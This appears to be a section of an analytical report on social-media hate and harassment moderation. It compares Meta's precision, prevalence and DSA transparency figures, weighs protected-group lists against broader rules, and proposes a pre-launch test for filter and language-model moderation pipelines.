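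Instead of removing a post, a platform can show it to fewer people, leave it out of recommendations, stop its author from earning money with it, or ask the author to reconsider. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), users can have a first minor penalty lifted by completing a short course on the rules, and nearly half of those who answered a question about it said they had not known the rule they broke.

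Meta removes abusive content from Facebook far more often than it reduces its distribution. The *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts 923,388 posts and comments removed for hateful conduct in the EU between January and June 2025, and 48,115 demoted. For bullying and harassment, it counts about 1.36 million removed and 2,119 demoted.

Appeals work best when someone other than the original judge decides them. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to AI. A model that misclassified a quotation as an insult may well repeat the error on appeal. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported that Meta planned to send more of its human review requests to language models by the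 end of the year.

Checking a random sample of unflagged posts takes a lot of reading because violations are so rare among them. In the example, the two models miss 2,800 violations among almost 100 million unflagged posts, or about 1 in 36,000. Analysts would have to read about 3.6 million random posts to find 100 of them. They can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below the filter's threshold, but this won't find attacks that the filter scores close to zero.

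### Meta's figures before and after January 2025

When Meta narrowed its hate policy in January 2025, it also began to rely more on user reports to find less severe violations, while continuing to search for the most severe ones itself. Meta's own reports since then give two main measures, the precision of its removals and the prevalence of violations (the estimated share of all views that are of violating content).

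The figures in the table come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), and from the two 2025 reports already mentioned. They cover all types of violation unless the table specifies one.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | One or two in ten removals in December | Bullying and harassment 0.06–0.07% on Facebook |
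| January–March 2025 | Halved in the US | Bullying and harassment 0.07–0.08% on Facebook |
| April–June 2025 | Down more than 75% in the US since the changes began | No rise reported for hate, harassment or incitement |
| July–September 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook, 87% on Instagram | Bullying and harassment up on Facebook |
| October–December 2025 | Steady, except for a bug that briefly more than doubled false positives | No rise reported for hate, harassment or incitement |
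| January–June 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | No rise reported for hate, harassment or incitement |

Meta attributed much of the rise in harassment in the third quarter of 2025 to changes in reviewer training, which affected how reviewers labelled the posts Meta samples to measure prevalence.

The fall in mistakes is weak evidence of better accuracy, because the number of mistakes also depends on how much a company removes. If 15% of removals are mistakes, a platform that removes 1,000 posts makes 150 mistakes, and one that removes 500 makes 75 without being any more accurate. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, argues that Meta's improvement came partly from looking for fewer violations. The figures give this some support. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of content for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest number since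 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). A precision of 91% is also only slightly above the better end of the estimate for December 2024, although the two measures may not be directly comparable.

Steady prevalence is also weak evidence that hateful speech did not increase. Meta measures prevalence against its current policy, which no longer seems to forbid statements such as "immigrants are filth", so the measured share could stay flat while people posted more of them. In 2026 Meta also began to use AI to measure prevalence. If the enforcement and measurement models miss the same posts, those posts will be absent from both counts.

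### Data under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms in the EU to report on their moderation, including their error rates. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports written to a common template, which cover the second half of 2025. These are some of the companies' own figures for their automated systems across all kinds of violation.

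| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 1.00 although its systems miss nearly half of the violations, because violations are so rare.

The table is a poor basis for ranking platforms. YouTube's recall of 0.15% probably reflects a different way of counting, since the company would have little reason to run a system that found so few violations. Trujillo and colleagues also found that companies' own figures conflict. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative under its rules, but it entered only 170,000 in the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

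Meta's earlier DSA report, for January to June 2025, separates the three rules that matter most here.

| Facebook rule, EU | Removals | Automated share | Appeals | Appeals that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |

Facebook automates about half of its removals for hateful conduct but far fewer for harassment and incitement. Those two rules are the main protection for people outside the list, who therefore probably depend more on somebody reporting the abuse and a moderator agreeing. Some of this difference is reasonable because harassment and threats often depend on context.

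Error rates also vary by language. Facebook later restored some of the posts and comments it had removed automatically, ranging from 6% in Slovenian to 25% in Maltese, with English at 11%. These figures are only rough indicators of accuracy, because many authors never appeal.

### What is missing for unlisted targets

None of these figures show how often the platforms miss dehumanising speech about artists or drug users. Meta reports prevalence, removals, appeals and restorations for hateful conduct as a whole, not by target. A post that calls landlords vermin without breaking a rule counts as harmless in all of these measures.

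Meta's harassment figures don't fill the gap, because they count only harassment that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context, which leaves out a lot of coded abuse. The European Commission has given all platforms common categories for their reports, but a researcher comparing listed and unlisted groups would also need to know which group each post targets.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted abusive comments about one occupational group, US lawmakers, before and after Meta's changes. Ynetnews reports in *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* that hateful comments, including racist, sexist and homophobic slurs, rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900. In The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), a Meta spokesman replied that the prevalence of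 hateful conduct did not increase during 2025.

Both statements can be true. An extra 23,000 hateful comments would be too few to visibly change a share of all views on Facebook, even if they made life much worse for the people receiving them. Meta's changes may not have caused the increase, because people may also have written more about politicians in that period. The share of comments that were abusive would be better evidence.

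Platforms also leave up a lot of abuse of listed groups, even when somebody reports it. In early 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 Instagram accounts and posts that it judged hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News. The League chose which material to report, so 7% is not an estimate of Instagram's recall. Davies (2026) covered similar complaints about several platforms from Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes under the DSA. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Adding unlisted groups to a policy won't help them much if the platform doesn't enforce its existing policy.

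### The case for keeping lists

Opponents of a broader rule worry first about political speech. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objects to the DSA because it fears companies will apply Europe's restrictions everywhere, including to speech the US constitution protects. Its argument is about moderation in general, but it is stronger against a rule that covers politicians, police officers and bankers.

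Two Oversight Board decisions show how such mistakes happen. In January 2023 the Board reversed the removal of a post containing the Iranian protest slogan "Death to Khamenei", which it read as political rhetoric, not a threat. Later that year it reversed the removal of a video in which a Cuban woman called the country's men rats because they did not stand up to the government. Meta had treated this as dehumanisation based on sex. Moderators will have many more chances to misjudge dissent under a rule that has no list of protected groups.

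A list of protected groups also limits the operator's discretion. Anyone can check whether a policy includes religion, but a rule against speech that "dehumanises people as members of a group" leaves more to the company's judgement. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, complained in 2018 that companies' rules on hate and harassment did not make clear what counted as an offence.

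Governments could take advantage of that vagueness. In the first half of 2025, EU authorities sent Meta 1,965 orders to act against allegedly illegal content on Facebook, 391 of which concerned hateful conduct. Meta first checks the content against its own rules and removes it if it violates them. If it doesn't, the company considers blocking it in the country concerned. Under a rule that protected every group, a minister who objected to a post calling police officers pigs might therefore get it removed for everyone, whereas a court order could have blocked it in only one country.

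The last objection is that a rule that protects everyone could do less for the people who most need protection. The legal scholar Mari Matsuda argued in 1989 that the law should punish racist speech only when it targets a historically oppressed group. More recently, EFF, a digital rights group, condemned Meta policy changes that permit more hate towards vulnerable communities, and an article published by OpenGlobalRights argued that the changes neglect human rights. A UN opinion piece from UNIS Vienna warned that weaker enforcement would expose refugees, migrants and LGBTIQ+ people to more abuse. None of these sources discusses category-free detection, but all are concerned with protecting groups that already face discrimination.

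The earlier example shows how a broader rule could divert attention from those groups. Suppose moderators can review 30,000 posts a day. With a list, the two models send them about 32,000, so they can review 93%. Without a list, the models send about 47,000, even if the models' error rates don't change, and moderators can review only 64%. Attacks on Muslims would wait behind insults to football referees unless the platform prioritised the attacks.

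### Replies to these objections

Graded responses partly answer the objection about political speech. A platform can remove a call to burn landlords' houses, stop recommending a post that calls them vermin, and leave up a post that says they are bleeding tenants dry. This limits the damage from mistakes but doesn't prevent them. When Facebook users in the EU challenged actions for hateful conduct, Meta reversed 46% of the challenged demotions and 12% of the challenged removals. One would expect more reversals for demotions, because Meta demotes some posts that do not break its rules. Still, a platform that quietly makes many uncertain decisions can restrict a lot of legitimate speech.

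Open lists leave room for new groups while keeping the focus on discrimination, especially if they set a condition for adding groups, as Google's rule for publishers does. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, has argued that laws against incitement should cover all the grounds recognised in equality law, not just the three in Article 20(2). Moderators would still have much discretion unless the company published a list of the groups it added and its reasons for adding them.

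Emergency additions to the list of protected groups would protect a group for a limited time when violence seems likely. Meta already has crisis measures for tightening enforcement in a particular place. In April 2025 the Oversight Board found that Meta had been too slow to use them during the anti-Muslim and anti-immigrant riots in Britain, which began on 30 July 2024. Meta designated the country a high-risk location on 6 August. The Board also ruled that Meta should have removed three posts about the riots, one of which urged people to set fire to buildings where migrants lived. Migrants already had some protection under Meta's rules. The response would probably have taken longer for an unlisted group, such as librarians, because Meta would also have had to decide that the group needed protection. An alarm that tracks hostility towards any group could start the process sooner, and a fixed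 end date would make the power harder to abuse.

EFF is right that reforms can protect both free expression and marginalised users. Appeals can correct some mistakes, but most people don't appeal. Facebook restored 22,804 items after appeals over hateful conduct in the EU in the first half of 2025, about 2.5% of its removals under that rule. Judging by Meta's precision figures, around one in ten removals of all kinds is mistaken. If the error rate for hateful conduct is near that average, appeals correct only a minority of the errors.

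The objections to removing dehumanising speech about any group are therefore much stronger than the objections to detecting it. But no appeal procedure fully removes the risk that a later owner or government will use the same system for censorship.

### A test to run before launch

The published figures can't show whether a system treats unlisted targets fairly, so a platform would have to measure this itself. It could start with 300 dehumanising posts, based on real ones but reworded so that they aren't in any model's training data. Writers would adapt each post to several listed groups, such as Muslims and women, and several unlisted ones, such as artists, landlords and drug users, dropping any post that makes no sense for one of the groups. The set would also need matched harmless posts, including criticism, quotations and posts that condemn an insult.

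Two posts that differ only in the group they name may not be equally serious. At least five people with different political views should rate the severity of each version without seeing the policy's list of protected groups. Other raters should judge a version that says "these people" instead of naming the group. If "parasites" is rated less severe when the target is landlords, the platform should compare those posts with others of the same severity rather than require the same decision for every pair.

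Engineers then run the complete system on these posts without acting on the results. Meta already does something similar when it logs what a new tool would have done and has people check those decisions before letting the tool act. Recording what happens at each stage lets engineers separate the two kinds of miss, as an invented set of results shows.

| Target | Dehumanising posts | Missed by the filter | Flagged, then allowed by the language model | Total missed |
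|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 300 | 45 | 26 | 24% |
| Artists | 300 | 150 | 15 | 55% |
| Landlords | 300 | 60 | 120 | 60% |

The filter causes most of the misses for posts about artists, which suggests a failure to transfer, and the remedy is a better filter. The filter catches most of the posts about landlords, but the language model then allows many of them. If the model's answers identify the comparison and apply the exception for criticism, these misses are exclusion by definition. Policy writers can then use the severity ratings to help decide whether the exception is too wide.

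With 300 posts per group, a miss rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect gaps as large as these. Measuring the false-positive rate takes a much larger sample. A system that wrongly flags none of 300 harmless posts could still have a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean a million wrongly flagged posts a day in the example. Measuring a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 harmless posts. The platform can collect them by running the system on ordinary posts that mention each group, without acting on its flags, and having people check everything it flags.

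The platform should report misses and false flags separately for every group, language and level of severity, because an average would hide poor detection of speech about artists if the results for speech about Muslims were good. It should also decide beforehand how large a gap would delay the launch, and repeat the test whenever it changes the policy, the filter or the language model.
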